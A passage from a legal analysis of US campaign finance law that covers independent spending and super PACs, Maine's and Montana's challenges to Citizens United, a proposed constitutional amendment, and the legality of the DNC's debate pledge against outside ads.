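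The rule against capping independent spending depends mostly on the claim that such spending neither corrupts nor appears to corrupt. In *Buckley* (1976), the justices agreed that contributions to candidates are a form of political expression, but they still let Congress cap them because contributions can corrupt. If independent spending posed a similar danger, Congress would have a good argument for capping it too, even though it is speech. Slogans such as "money is not speech" therefore attack a less important part of the argument.

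The narrow definition of corruption matters mostly because it makes that claim easier to defend. It is quite believable that few officials sell votes in return for ads, but much less so that they feel no gratitude to someone who spends $5 million to elect them.

### Does independent spending corrupt?

Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote for the four dissenters in *Citizens United*, thought that the majority was wrong about corruption even on its own definition. (The dissenters also argued that companies differ from people in ways that justify stricter limits, but that argument would not support a cap on individuals.)

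Stevens relied on the record from *McConnell*, where trial judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly had studied how election ads worked before the 2002 law. She found that companies and unions routinely told members of Congress when they ran ads that affected their races, and that the members were grateful. Members especially liked outside groups to run the negative ads, so that they could stay positive themselves. Some members suggested that donors give to particular interest groups, with the understanding that the money would help the members' campaigns. After the election, the groups often asked for credit. Dale Bumpers, a former senator, testified that members would look favourably on the people who financed such groups when they later wanted to discuss legislation. A lobbyist testified that this kind of spending could sometimes buy far more influence than direct gifts. In addition, 80% of Americans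 believed that officials gave special consideration to organisations whose ads had helped them.

All this shows gratitude and access, which the majority did not count as corruption. Stevens answered that selling access differs only in degree from selling a vote, and that access gives both sides the chance to make a deal. The record contained no proven trade of a vote for an ad, but he gave this little weight because Congress had compiled much of the record, and members were unlikely to document their own bribes. Such trades are also hard to prove, since politicians have several reasons for any vote and don't admit to selling one. Stevens added that a company could threaten an official without spending anything, if the official knew it could pay for millions of dollars of attack ads.

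His best example was the Court's own ruling in *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009). Don Blankenship, the head of a coal company with a case before West Virginia's highest court, supported Brent Benjamin, a lawyer running for a seat on that court. He gave Benjamin's campaign $1,000, the legal maximum. He also gave almost $2.5 million to a group that attacked Benjamin's opponent, and he spent just over $500,000 himself on independent support for Benjamin. Benjamin won and refused to step aside from the company's case. The Supreme Court ruled that he had to, because the risk of bias was too great.

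Nearly all of Blankenship's money was independent. If $3 million of independent spending can create an intolerable risk that a judge will favour the spender, it is hard to see why it could never create even the appearance of corruption in a senator. Kennedy replied that *Caperton* concerned a party's right to a fair trial and required only that the judge withdraw. The remedy was indeed different, since a judge's withdrawal restricts nobody's speech. That explains why the Court did not have to allow a spending cap in *Caperton*, but it does little to show that the spending was harmless.

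Events since 2010 have made the claim harder to believe. Stevens was writing before super PACs existed, and much of his evidence concerned interest groups with their own agendas. Many super PACs now exist to elect one person. Jeb Bush, a Republican, spent the first half of 2015 helping a super PAC raise about $100 million before he formally announced his run for president. In such cases, the candidate knows who gave the money, and the donors are aware of that.

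In Buckley (1976), the Supreme Court assumed that an ad made without the campaign's help might be of little use to the candidate. This is sometimes true, but candidates are unlikely to help raise $100 million for a group whose ads they think are useless, and they can be grateful even for ads that fail.

*SpeechNow* has its own weakness, because a gift to pay for an ad might corrupt someone even if the ad itself cannot. Suppose a senator privately promises a donor a change in the tax code in return for $5 million to a super PAC. The super PAC's staff know nothing about the deal, and they plan and buy their ads without talking to the senator. The ads are independent in the ordinary sense, but the gift that paid for them was a bribe. Sentelle wrote that independent spending leaves no corrupt "quid" to exchange, but this example seems to supply one. Defenders of the ruling can reply that bribery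 law already forbids the deal. But the justices in *Buckley* did not think bribery laws were enough for gifts to candidates, so defenders need to explain why they are enough for gifts to super PACs.

Defenders of the rulings usually begin with free speech. The Institute for Justice (2010), the libertarian law firm that represented SpeechNow, said the decision expanded free speech by letting citizens' groups speak out in elections. *D.C. Circuit Strikes Down Caps on Contributions to Independent Expenditure Committees* (2010), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that the decision fits the long-established right to join with others to express a view. On this account, spending on speech is, in practice, speech. If a government let people criticise the president but made it a crime to spend more than $1,000 on printing the criticism, they would not be free to criticise.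 And if one rich person may spend $110,000 on ads, it is odd to stop 30 people of ordinary means from hiring a producer together.

Defenders also point out that candidates feel grateful for many kinds of support, including newspaper endorsements, union members who knock on doors and celebrities who appear at rallies. If gratitude were a good enough reason to restrict speech, Congress could restrict all of these, and incumbents would be writing the restrictions. Kennedy made a similar point when he objected that a theory of corruption based on influence has no limiting principle.

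The best defence of the rulings is probably that a cap on independent spending would stop a great deal of honest speech to prevent a few deals. One can accept that argument and still believe that independent spending sometimes corrupts. The Court, however, said that it never corrupts or even appears to. That factual claim looks weak after *Caperton* and 16 years of super PACs, but it binds lower courts as a matter of law. A trial judge cannot depart from it because of new evidence about a particular super PAC, so only the Supreme Court or a constitutional amendment can remove it.

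### What lawmakers can still regulate

The three rulings leave a good deal of campaign finance law standing.

Courts have upheld disclosure rules much more readily than caps. In *Citizens United*, every justice except Clarence Thomas upheld the rules that make groups identify themselves in their ads and report certain donors. All nine judges in *SpeechNow* agreed that the group had to register and report as a political committee. Disclosure doesn't stop anyone from speaking, and it helps voters judge what they hear and authorities detect illegal money. Groups can claim an exemption if they show a reasonable probability that their donors would face threats or harassment.

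Kennedy expected disclosure to do much of what caps used to do. He wrote that the internet would let shareholders and citizens see quickly who was paying for political speech. That has not happened for the large sums that pass through nonprofits with secret donors. A political committee must report all its larger donors, including those who pay for the office rent, while other groups must report only those who gave to further independent expenditures. The three rulings do not require this gap, and Congress could narrow it. Any new law would have to be narrowly tailored to its purpose, because the Supreme Court set that standard for disclosure rules in 2021.

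Congress may still cap what each donor gives directly to a candidate, and Sentelle said explicitly that *SpeechNow* did not affect those limits. In 2014, however, the Supreme Court struck down the overall limit on one person's gifts to all candidates and parties. Congress may also cap coordinated spending, although *NRSC v. FEC* raised separate questions about parties that coordinate with their own candidates. If the rules on coordination are loose, a donor can pay for unlimited spending that helps a candidate almost as much as a contribution would.

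Federal law bars foreign nationals from contributing to or spending on American elections. *Citizens United* left open whether the government has a compelling interest in preventing foreign influence. In 2011, a federal court upheld the ban for foreign citizens living temporarily in the United States, and the Supreme Court affirmed that decision in 2012 without writing an opinion.

The government may offer candidates public money on condition that they limit their own spending. *Buckley* struck down compulsory limits on campaign spending but upheld this arrangement for presidential candidates, because a candidate who wants to spend more can turn down the money.

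Public funding resembles the DNC pledge in that a candidate accepts a restriction in return for something valuable. It also has the same weakness, because the candidate's agreement cannot bind outside groups that have not agreed to the restriction. In 1985 the Supreme Court struck down a law that limited what independent PACs could spend to support presidential candidates who had taken public money.

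### What follows for the DNC

Congress can enforce its laws with fines and prison, but if it capped independent spending in presidential primaries at $1 million per group, courts would strike down the law under *Buckley* and *Citizens United*. A cap on gifts to super PACs would conflict with *SpeechNow*.

The DNC cannot cap the spending either, because it has no authority over the groups. The First Amendment is not the obstacle, since it restrains the government and the DNC is a private organisation with First Amendment rights of its own. If the DNC ordered a super PAC to stop at $1 million, the super PAC could ignore the order, and the DNC could not fine it and would have no law to enforce in court.

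If courts completely reversed the three rulings, Congress and the states would regain the power to cap outside spending, but the DNC would still have to persuade them to use it.

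## Maine and Montana: attempts to get around those rulings

Maine and Montana have each passed a law against outside money that its supporters say is compatible with *Citizens United*. Maine caps donations to the groups that buy independent ads, while Montana takes away the power of companies and nonprofits to spend on elections. A federal judge has blocked Maine's law, and opponents have asked another to block Montana's before it takes effect. The DNC favours a more ambitious remedy, a constitutional amendment.

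### Maine's cap on gifts to super PACs

In November 2024, almost 75% of Maine's voters approved a ballot initiative that bars any person or organisation from giving a single PAC more than $5,000 a year for independent spending. The limit applies only to money spent for or against candidates for state and local office.

Suppose the donor with $5 million wants to influence a race for governor of Maine. Under the law, the donor could give a super PAC at most $5,000, so the super PAC would need 999 more donors giving that amount to raise $5 million. The donor could still spend the remaining $4,995,000 on ads personally, because the law does not limit spending.

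In *If not now, when?*, Lawrence Lessig (2026) explains the theory behind the law. Lessig, a Harvard law professor, helped start the initiative through his nonprofit, Equal Citizens, and wanted a test case for the Supreme Court. He argues that *Citizens United* concerned only the relationship between a candidate and whoever buys the ads. Coordination rules keep those two apart, so they have no chance to make a deal if everyone obeys the law.

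But the rules leave donors and candidates free to discuss a gift to a super PAC. According to Lessig, the judges in *SpeechNow*, who struck down the federal cap on gifts to such groups, made a logical mistake by assuming that if a group's spending is harmless, gifts to it must be too.

Maine's defenders also rely on *Buckley*'s distinction between contributions and spending, and on the fact that the Supreme Court has never reviewed *SpeechNow*. Equal Citizens (2025) points out that even the *Citizens United* majority described contribution limits as an accepted way to prevent corrupt deals.

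Lessig seems right that such gifts can corrupt. Whether this justifies a cap is less clear, because a cap also restricts donors who have never spoken to the candidate. A state could instead forbid donors to arrange such gifts with candidates, without restricting other donors. But private conversations are hard to police, and the justices in *Buckley* allowed Congress to cap all large gifts to candidates even though most donors wanted nothing improper.

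### The case against Maine's law

Two Maine PACs, Dinner Table Action and For Our Future, and their founder, Alex Titcomb, sued in December 2024. Both PACs rely heavily on gifts above the limit. The state agreed not to enforce the limit before a ruling, so the limit has never restricted anyone.

On 15 July 2025, in *Dinner Table Action v. Schneider*, Magistrate Judge Karen Frink Wolf of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine permanently blocked the state's cap on gifts to super PACs. The cap's defenders had argued that candidates could trade official acts for gifts to friendly super PACs, and cited two criminal cases alleging such deals. Wolf was willing to assume that these gifts could be part of a corrupt bargain, but read *Citizens United* as holding that independent spending carries too little danger of corruption to justify a limit, even if it carries some. Wolf reasoned that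 a gift that pays for such spending is one step further from the candidate, so it must be even less dangerous.

Judge Wolf accepted only for the sake of argument that gifts to super PACs corrupt, so Lessig overstates when he writes that the judge acknowledged it.

The "one step further" reasoning is the weakest part of the decision. It fits a donor who sends a cheque to a super PAC and has no contact with the candidate. But a donor who dines with the candidate is arguably closer to the candidate than the super PAC's own staff, who are not allowed to discuss their ads with the campaign. Still, Wolf had little room to rule differently, because five federal appeals courts and Alaska's highest court had already read *Citizens United* the same way.

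The defenders also argued that big gifts at least look corrupt, and offered the landslide vote and a survey as evidence. Wolf replied that Justice Stevens had cited public cynicism in his *Citizens United* dissent and had not persuaded the majority. Finally, the defenders argued that officials can become dependent on funders who are not their voters, which they called "dependence corruption". They admitted that Supreme Court precedent ruled out this argument and that they were making it mainly to preserve it for a higher court.

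Wolf also blocked a disclosure rule in the same law that required groups to name everyone who had given money for independent spending, even a few dollars. The First Circuit Court of Appeals, which covers Maine, had upheld a Rhode Island rule that applied to donors of more than $1,000, so Maine could probably pass a similar rule.

### The appeal and the Supreme Court

Maine and Equal Citizens appealed to the First Circuit, which had never ruled on such caps. Davis (2026), in *Federal appeals court hears Maine test case on regulating super PACs*, describes the hearing on 29 July 2026. Judge Ojetta Rogeriee Thompson asked whether a million-dollar gift to a super PAC set up for one candidate didn't at least look corrupt. Judge Seth Aframe said that groups clearly have a right to raise and spend unlimited money, and that the question was whether they can get it from one person or must go to 1,000.

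The cap would severely limit a new group with a few rich backers and no mailing list, which describes many super PACs and SpeechNow in 2008. Aframe's question makes the cap sound more modest than that, because a super PAC could still spend as much as it raised.

Charles Miller, a lawyer for the PACs, said afterwards that the law was settled but that the judges were "clearly taking the argument seriously". But tough questions only weakly predict how judges will vote. A year earlier, the First Circuit had refused to let Maine enforce a different campaign finance law, and Miller told the Bangor Daily News (2025) that part of that decision could affect this case. The court does not appear to have ruled on the cap by early December 2026.

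The Supreme Court has not considered Maine's law, but its recent decision on another limit is a bad sign for the law. In *NRSC v. FEC*, on 30 June 2026, the Court struck down limits on what parties spend in coordination with their candidates and overruled one of its earlier decisions, as Skadden's *NRSC v. FEC* (2026) explains. According to JURIST's *Supreme Court strikes down caps on political party spending with candidates*, the majority rejected several justifications for the limits, including the need to curb donors' "undue influence". Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who wrote the 6–3 majority opinion, was also one of the nine judges who decided *SpeechNow*.

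If the First Circuit upholds the cap, its ruling will contradict those of the other appeals courts, and the Supreme Court will probably take the case to settle the conflict. If Maine loses, it will have to petition the Court, which receives more than 8,000 petitions in a typical year and turns down the vast majority.

Maine's cap could take effect before the state's 2028 primaries if the First Circuit rules for it soon and the Supreme Court does not intervene. It would not apply to the presidential race or any other federal race.

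A Supreme Court victory for Maine could change federal races too. The $5,000 federal limit that the *SpeechNow* judges refused to apply is still in the statute, so the FEC might be able to enforce it against super PACs again. That is unlikely to happen in time for the 2028 primaries. Even if the First Circuit ruled in early 2027 and the Supreme Court took the case that spring, the justices might not decide it until June 2028, and the primaries usually end in June.

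### Montana's change to corporate law

Montana's plan is to withhold from companies the power to spend on elections. Companies exist only because state law creates them, and state law gives them their powers, such as owning property and signing contracts. Bloomberg Government's *Dark Money Critics Wield Corporate Law Against Citizens United* (2026) explains that these laws usually reserve the state's right to change those powers later.

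Tom Moore, who works at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wrote a paper that helped inspire the plan. In *Transparent Election Initiative* (2025), he presents the plan as a way to undo *Citizens United* without the Supreme Court or a constitutional amendment. He accepts that lawmakers may not restrict a corporation's right to spend independently, but argues that no court has said a state must give corporations the ability to spend on politics.

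The organisers, led by former Montana official Jeff Mangan, first proposed a state constitutional amendment, which failed a legal review in January 2026, according to the Daily Inter Lake (2026). They then proposed an ordinary statute, Initiative 194. Business groups tried to keep it off the ballot, but the Montana Supreme Court unanimously dismissed their challenge. As News From The States reported, the justices said courts should generally not review an initiative's constitutionality before the vote, so their decision does not mean the measure is constitutional.

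Montana voters approved the Montana Plan by 65% to 34% on 3 November 2026. Mabie (2026) reports in *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge* that it covers state, local and federal elections and will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court intervenes. According to Common Dreams, it applies to what the organisers call "artificial persons", which include nonprofits, trusts and partnerships as well as ordinary companies.

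The measure would therefore block different routes from Maine's. The donor with $5 million could not pay for ads in a Montana race through a company or a 501(c)(4), which would close the most common way to hide a donor's name. But the measure would not restrict individuals, so the donor could still buy the ads personally.

### The main objection to Montana's plan

Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Montana voters take on Citizens United with a ballot initiative* that critics say the Supreme Court will not accept the theory. A state generally cannot require someone to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit. Suppose Montana changed its corporate law so that companies no longer had the power to criticise the governor. The state could say it had banned nothing and only declined to grant a power, but any court would recognise this as censorship.

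Kennedy answered a similar argument in *Citizens United*. The *Austin* ruling had treated the special advantages that states give corporations, such as limited liability, as a reason to limit corporate spending. Kennedy replied that a state cannot require corporations to give up First Amendment rights in exchange for those advantages. In a 1978 dissent that no other justice joined, Justice William Rehnquist had come even closer to Tom Moore's theory, arguing that a corporation has only the rights that its charter gives it or that its business requires.

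Tom Moore is right that the Court has never ruled on a law written quite like Montana's. But the law has the same effect as the bans the Court has struck down, and judges are likely to care more about that effect than about where the law appears in the state code. Winger (2026) notes in *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative* that the law also exempts news companies. That exemption is hard to avoid, but it brings back Kennedy's question of how to decide which companies count as the press.

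In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down Montana's century-old ban on corporate election spending by a 5–4 vote, without hearing oral argument. Montana's voters approved another ban that year, but it was no longer in effect by 2013, according to Ballotpedia.

### The lawsuit in Montana

Several conservative nonprofits and the Montana Republican Party filed a federal lawsuit on election night, 18 minutes before the Associated Press called the result. The party is not a corporation, but it says it relies on corporate gifts to pay for independent spending. The plaintiffs also call the law's terms vague. Judge William Mercer, a Trump appointee, has the case.

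On 16 November, *AG Knudsen won't defend Montana political spending in federal court* (Ambarian, 2026) reported that Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, will not defend the law. Knudsen says it infringes free speech (O'Neil, 2026, *Knudsen won’t defend I-194’s constitutionality*). The sponsors have asked to defend it themselves (O’Brien, 2026, *With AG out, group steps up to defend Mont. ban*).

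Even if Mercer lets them, they may not be able to appeal. In *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the private sponsors of a California initiative had no standing to appeal after state officials declined to. If Mercer strikes down Montana's law and no state official appeals, the case could end there. Hawaii's legislature passed a similar law in May 2026. That law is also in court and might then become the main test of the theory.

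Montana's law is the only one of these measures that could both take effect before the 2028 primaries and cover a federal race, but a court will probably block it. Even if Mercer does not block it, federal campaign law generally overrides state rules on paying for federal elections, although supporters would reply that this is a rule about corporations. The law would also have little effect on the presidential primary as a whole, because Montana is a small state that usually votes in June. Companies and nonprofits could keep advertising in Iowa or South Carolina until those states passed similar laws. By March 2026, supporters were working on such laws in 23 states, according to Bloomberg Government.

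### A constitutional amendment

A constitutional amendment could overturn all three rulings at once. Congress can propose one by a two-thirds vote in each house, which means 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Then 38 states have to ratify it. If 34 states ask for a convention, it can also propose amendments, but the country has never amended the Constitution this way.

The Senate has held one serious vote on a constitutional amendment to undo *Citizens United*. In September 2014, senators voted 54 to 42, along party lines, to move ahead with it. That was six votes short of the 60 needed to end debate and 13 short of the 67 that might have been needed to pass it. Members of Congress have introduced new versions since, but neither house has approved one. More than 20 states have called on Congress to act, well short of the 38 needed to ratify an amendment, and some of those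 states might still reject the final wording.

An amendment's effect would depend on its wording. The 2014 proposal would have let Congress and the states set reasonable limits on the money that candidates and others raise and spend to influence elections. It would also have let them ban corporate spending. Some other proposals would only deny constitutional rights to corporations, so the donor with $5 million could still spend all of it personally.

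Opponents object that an amendment like the 2014 one would let incumbents limit the speech of people who want to replace them. The 2014 text protected freedom of the press and required limits to be reasonable, but courts would have to decide what those words mean, and supporters of limits do not trust the current Supreme Court to do so.

The DNC's August 2025 resolution called a constitutional amendment part of a full remedy because the three rulings interpret the Constitution, and neither a party rule nor an ordinary law can override them. The Supreme Court could reverse itself, but *NRSC v. FEC* suggests that it is moving away from that. With the right wording, an amendment would also let Congress limit what an individual spends on ads, which Maine and Montana do not attempt.

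An amendment could cover presidential and congressional races, but it has almost no chance of taking effect before the 2028 primaries. In 1971, states agreed on lowering the voting age to 18 and ratified that amendment in about 100 days, but this proposal lacks such consensus. Even if states ratified an amendment like the 2014 one, Congress would still have to pass a law setting the limits.

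## The party's right to set terms for its own debates

The DNC can require presidential candidates to denounce super PAC ads before they debate because it is not part of the government. If Congress imposed the same requirement, courts would almost certainly strike it down, because the First Amendment protects the right to stay silent as well as the right to speak. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), for example, the Supreme Court ruled that New Hampshire could not punish a driver for covering up the state motto, "Live Free or Die", on a licence plate.

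Public officials who promote campaign codes let candidates refuse to sign them. California's election officials must tell candidates that signing the state's code is voluntary, according to the *Code of Fair Campaign Practices Pledge Form*. A form from Altamont, Utah, is also voluntary, but it is closer to the DNC's pledge because candidates who sign it promise to "immediately and publicly repudiate" supporters who use unfair methods.

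### When a private group counts as the government

The First Amendment applies only to state action, which means conduct by the government or conduct treated as the government's own. A private group's conduct can count if it is something that traditionally only governments have done. Few activities qualify. Running a public election does, but supplying electricity does not, even if the supplier is a state-regulated monopoly.

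Political parties are a difficult case because they help choose public officials. Texas Democrats once kept Black voters out of their primaries and defended this as the decision of a private association. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1944. In *Terry v. Adams* (1953), it ruled against the Jaybirds, a private club in one Texas county that held a whites-only vote before the official primary. The club's winners almost always took office, so its vote effectively decided the election. A party is therefore not exempt from the Constitution just because it calls itself private.

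### Johnson v. Commission on Presidential Debates

In 2012 Gary Johnson, a Libertarian, and Jill Stein of the Green Party were each on enough state ballots to have a mathematical chance of becoming president. Neither got into the televised debates, each of which drew more than 59 million viewers. The Commission on Presidential Debates, a nonprofit that the two major parties had founded, admitted only candidates who averaged at least 15% in five national polls. Johnson, Stein and their parties sued the commission, the DNC, its Republican counterpart and both major-party candidates, claiming violations of antitrust law and the First Amendment.

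In *Johnson v. Commission on Presidential Debates* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the case. The challengers conceded that the defendants were not government actors but argued that the court should treat them as if they were. They compared the debates to a public park, where citizens have always gone to hear about politics, and to a company-owned town where the Supreme Court had applied the First Amendment in 1946. Judge Rosemary Collyer rejected the company-town comparison because the commission controlled only its own debates, not a whole town.

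The challengers also compared the debates to the Jaybirds' vote, arguing that a candidate left off the stage had no chance of winning. Collyer relied on a 1987 ruling that had rejected this comparison. The Jaybirds shut people out of politics altogether, but candidates who miss a debate can still appear on ballots, buy ads and win votes.

Collyer added that she could not have ordered the defendants to admit Johnson and Stein anyway, because choosing who takes part in a debate is political speech. Besides having no First Amendment right to take part, an excluded candidate therefore has to overcome the sponsor's First Amendment rights.

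An appeals court upheld the dismissal in August 2017. Brown (2017) noted for the majority in *Johnson v. Commission on Presidential Debates* that the complaint had not alleged any government action. Judge Cornelia Pillard disagreed with the majority about procedure but wrote separately that the First Amendment claim plainly failed. The U.S. Supreme Court (2018) declined to hear the case.

A Democrat who refused to sign the DNC's pledge and sued over it would probably lose for the same reason. But *Johnson* does not completely settle the matter. The challengers conceded that the defendants were private, so the judges never had to consider the best argument against that. The commission also had no role in nominating anyone, whereas the DNC writes the rules for choosing a nominee, whom states then put on the November ballot. A Democratic candidate could argue that this makes the DNC's debates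 part of the election.

### The DNC and Lyndon LaRouche

The DNC has already faced a version of that argument over a much harsher penalty. Lyndon LaRouche, a fringe figure who repeatedly sought the Democratic nomination, ran again in 1996. DNC chair Donald Fowler declared that LaRouche was not a genuine Democrat, citing racist and antisemitic beliefs and a history of defrauding contributors, and told state parties to disregard his votes. LaRouche stayed on the ballot in 26 states and received 597,853 votes, but the party refused to recognise the two delegates he claimed to have won.

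In *LaRouche v. Fowler*, Garland (1998) reviewed the earlier cases on whether a national party's rules are state action and found no clear answer. His own court had said in 1971 that the formulas for dividing delegates among the states were state action. The Supreme Court expressed "grave doubts" about a similar ruling in 1972, and by 1975 Garland's court was no longer willing to decide the question. Garland assumed without deciding that the DNC's conduct was state action, and rejected LaRouche's constitutional claims anyway.

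If the DNC may disregard votes for a candidate, it can presumably keep one out of a debate. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Fowler was deciding who counts as a Democrat, and few decisions are more central to a party's freedom. The DNC's loyalty pledge for the 2020 race also concerned who was a Democrat. It required candidates, including the independent senator Bernie Sanders, to affirm that they were Democrats and would serve as Democrats (Texas Public Radio, 2019). The 2028 pledge instead concerns how candidates respond to other people's ads. The DNC can say that opposing dark money is one of the party's values, and it cites the 2024 platform, but a candidate can be a sincere Democrat and still find super PACs acceptable.

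### The party's own First Amendment rights

The state action rule protects the DNC from candidates who sue under the First Amendment. If a legislature tried to interfere with the debates, the DNC could also rely on its right of association, which lets people with shared political aims organise and choose whom to include.

The Democratic Party won one of the main cases on this right. For its 1980 convention, national party rules allowed only voters who publicly declared themselves Democrats to help choose delegates, but Wisconsin let anyone vote in its Democratic primary and required delegates to follow the result. The Supreme Court held that Wisconsin could not force the party to accept delegates chosen that way, according to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *Democratic Party of United States v. Wisconsin ex rel. LaFollette (1981)*.

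In *Eu v. San Francisco County Democratic Central Committee* (1989), the Court struck down a California law that barred party committees from endorsing candidates in primaries. Lowenstein (1995), a law professor at UCLA, writes that *Eu* and an earlier Connecticut case gave parties broad protection against state regulation.

The protection has limits. *New York State Board of Elections v. Lopez Torres* (2008) arose when would-be judges complained that party leaders controlled the conventions that nominated candidates for the bench. The Supreme Court ruled against them and wrote that a party may choose a process it thinks will produce the nominee who best represents its platform. But the Court said a party has less freedom when the state gives it a role in the election.

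The DNC would have a strong case against a state law requiring it to admit every candidate polling at 5% or more to any debate held in the state, whether or not they had signed the pledge. A debate is the party's own event and does not decide whose name goes on a ballot.

### The Sandler Reiff memorandum

Seven months before the DNC announced its pledge, Joe Sandler and Aditi Prasad (2026), lawyers at the Washington firm Sandler Reiff, considered a similar plan for state parties in *Constitutionality of State Party Actions to Induce Primary Candidates*. They addressed the memo to "Interested Parties" and named no client. Sandler is a former general counsel of the DNC, so the memo is best read as advice from lawyers who know the party well, not as a neutral opinion.

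They asked whether a state Democratic party could pressure primary candidates into adopting the People's Pledge, with its payments to charity. They concluded that a state party could offer several things only to candidates who agree:

- **Debates:** A private sponsor may choose who takes part, as in *Johnson*.
- **Endorsements:** A party may support whomever it likes, and it may also censure candidates who refuse the pledge or break it.
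- **The voter file:** Candidates can get basic registration records from the state. The party may set conditions on what it has added, such as voters' answers to past canvassers and predictions of how they will vote.

Sandler and Prasad say, however, that the party cannot require the pledge for a place on the primary ballot if it controls access to the ballot and candidates have no other way to get on it, because the party is then doing the state's work. They say the same limits apply to a party convention whose nominee automatically goes on the general election ballot.

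Most of this applies to the DNC, and the section on debates applies most easily because *Johnson* involved national debates and the DNC was a defendant. If anything, a national party is less connected to government than a state party is. In 1996 the Supreme Court held that Virginia's Republican Party had to follow the Voting Rights Act when it ran a nominating convention. But when part of LaRouche's case returned to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, that court held in *LaRouche v. Fowler* (1999) that the section of the Act at issue did not cover the national Democratic Party.

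The memo also suggests that the DNC could have chosen a tougher penalty. Withholding endorsements would be of little use, since the DNC is supposed to stay neutral in the primary, but it could withhold its voter data, which presidential campaigns depend on. In December 2015 the DNC briefly cut off Bernie Sanders's campaign after a data breach. The campaign sued for breach of contract, and the DNC soon restored access. That dispute shows how valuable the data is and that a private party still has to keep its contracts.

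Conditions on ballot access are harder to apply to a presidential race. In some states, the parties decide which names appear on the presidential primary ballot. If the DNC told them to leave off everyone who refused the pledge, it would run into the limit that Sandler and Prasad describe. Refusing to seat a candidate's delegates would also be riskier than barring the candidate from a debate, although LaRouche lost a case over such a refusal. The DNC avoided both problems by attaching the pledge only to debates.

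### Federal rules on debates

Sandler and Prasad say that their conclusions hold under federal law as well as the Constitution, but they do not discuss the FEC's regulation on debates, 11 CFR 110.13. The regulation exists because companies may not give federal candidates anything of value, which would include two hours of national television. It lets media companies and some nonprofits stage debates without breaking that ban if they include at least two candidates, do not structure the debate to favour one over another, and choose participants by "pre-established objective criteria".

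Media companies will stage the DNC's debates, which makes them, rather than the DNC, responsible for using objective criteria, even if the DNC wrote them. The DNC does not qualify to stage debates because nonprofits qualify only if they do not support or oppose candidates or parties, and the DNC exists to support Democrats. A television network qualifies if no party or candidate owns or controls it. The DNC plans to name its media partners for the first two debates in January 2027.

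The pledge probably counts as pre-established, since the DNC published it about seven months before the first debate. It is less clear whether the pledge is objective. Anyone can check whether a candidate has signed it and completed a required statement, but the DNC decides which ads require a statement and has not published a test for borderline ones. If one nonprofit ran an ad praising candidate A's record on drug prices, another ran one praising candidate B's, and the DNC treated only the first as a campaign ad, only A would have to complete a statement to get into the debate.

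The pledge probably meets the standard anyway, because the DNC's decision cannot by itself exclude anyone. Candidate A can still debate by completing the statement. The risk is greatest if A refuses, argues that the DNC misread the ad, and can point to a similar ad that the DNC let pass. The DNC could reduce that risk by publishing a test in advance and giving reasons for each decision. A network could also argue that it was only covering a party event as news, which federal law generally allows.

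The FEC has not been strict about what counts as objective. Level the Playing Field (2020), a group that wants independents in the general election debates, argued that criteria are not objective if only major-party candidates can meet them. In *Level the Playing Field v. Federal Election Commission*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia told the FEC to reconsider complaints about the Commission on Presidential Debates. The FEC dismissed them again, and the court ruled in its favour in March 2019. The Supreme Court let that result stand.

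The lawsuit began in 2015 and took more than five years, so a candidate who complained to the FEC in June 2027 would probably not get an answer before the primaries ended. If the candidate won, the network would be found to have made an illegal corporate contribution and might have to pay a fine, but that would not put the candidate on stage.

A state-owned broadcaster would be a worse partner for the DNC than a commercial one. In *Arkansas Educational Television Commission v. Forbes* (1998), the Supreme Court let a state-owned network leave an independent candidate out of a debate, but only because the exclusion was reasonable and not based on his views. If a state-owned network turned away a candidate for refusing to criticise super PACs, it would have trouble showing that the candidate's views played no part. The DNC might answer that the party made the decision and the network only broadcast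 the event, but it can avoid the argument by choosing private partners.

### Free association and donors' privacy

Even if the pledge is legal, it might intrude on free association, as Lauer argues. People have good reasons to join groups and give to them privately. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP to hand over its membership lists, because members had lost jobs and faced violence after their names became public. Critics can argue that when a party makes 20 candidates condemn a lawful nonprofit, it treats giving to the group as shameful and may scare off donors.

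The pledge also covers many groups that Democrats like, such as the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation that is a 501(c)(4). If the Sierra Club paid for digital ads praising a candidate's climate record, the candidate might have to denounce the spending, even if they welcomed the help.

The privacy objection is fairly weak, because the denunciation would not make a Sierra Club donor any less anonymous. The donor might feel insulted, but political groups have to put up with criticism.

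The objection about forced speech is stronger. The usual reply is that candidates may decline the pledge, and those who do can still appear on ballots, win delegates, hold town halls and buy ads. That is realistic for someone already famous, but an unknown governor who declines may give up any serious chance of winning. Johnson and Stein made much the same complaint when they called exclusion from debates "an electoral death sentence".

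If a private group imposes the choice, it does not matter legally how painful it is. There is good reason for this, because the party's members have freedom of association too. If a court made the DNC include a candidate who rejected its debate conditions, the court would be forcing those members to associate with someone on terms they had refused. Still, some candidates will sign statements they do not believe, and voters will have a little less reason to trust what candidates say about money. The harm is probably small, because most voters will never see the statements.

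### People who want nothing from the party

As a private organization, the DNC can impose the pledge, but it can enforce it only by withholding things it offers, such as a debate podium or voter data. Candidates want these badly enough to sign the pledge. A super PAC does not need a podium, and it can buy voter data from commercial firms.

The party could put some indirect pressure on outside groups through the consultants who make their ads, many of whom also want work from party committees. In 2019 the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, House Democrats' campaign arm, said it would not do business with firms that worked for challengers to sitting Democratic members, but it dropped the policy two years later. If the DNC refused to hire firms that worked for super PACs in the presidential primary, some experienced ad makers might turn that work down. But a donor with $5 million could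 easily find a firm with no Democratic Party contracts to lose.

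## Massachusetts 2012: the People's Pledge and its copies

The people who run a super PAC want nothing from a political party, but they do want their candidate to win. In January 2012, two candidates for the US Senate in Massachusetts used that motive to discourage outside ads. Scott Brown, the Republican incumbent, and Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor running as a Democrat, agreed that if an outside group advertised to help one of them, that candidate would give half the ad's cost to a charity of the other's choice. They called this the People's Pledge.

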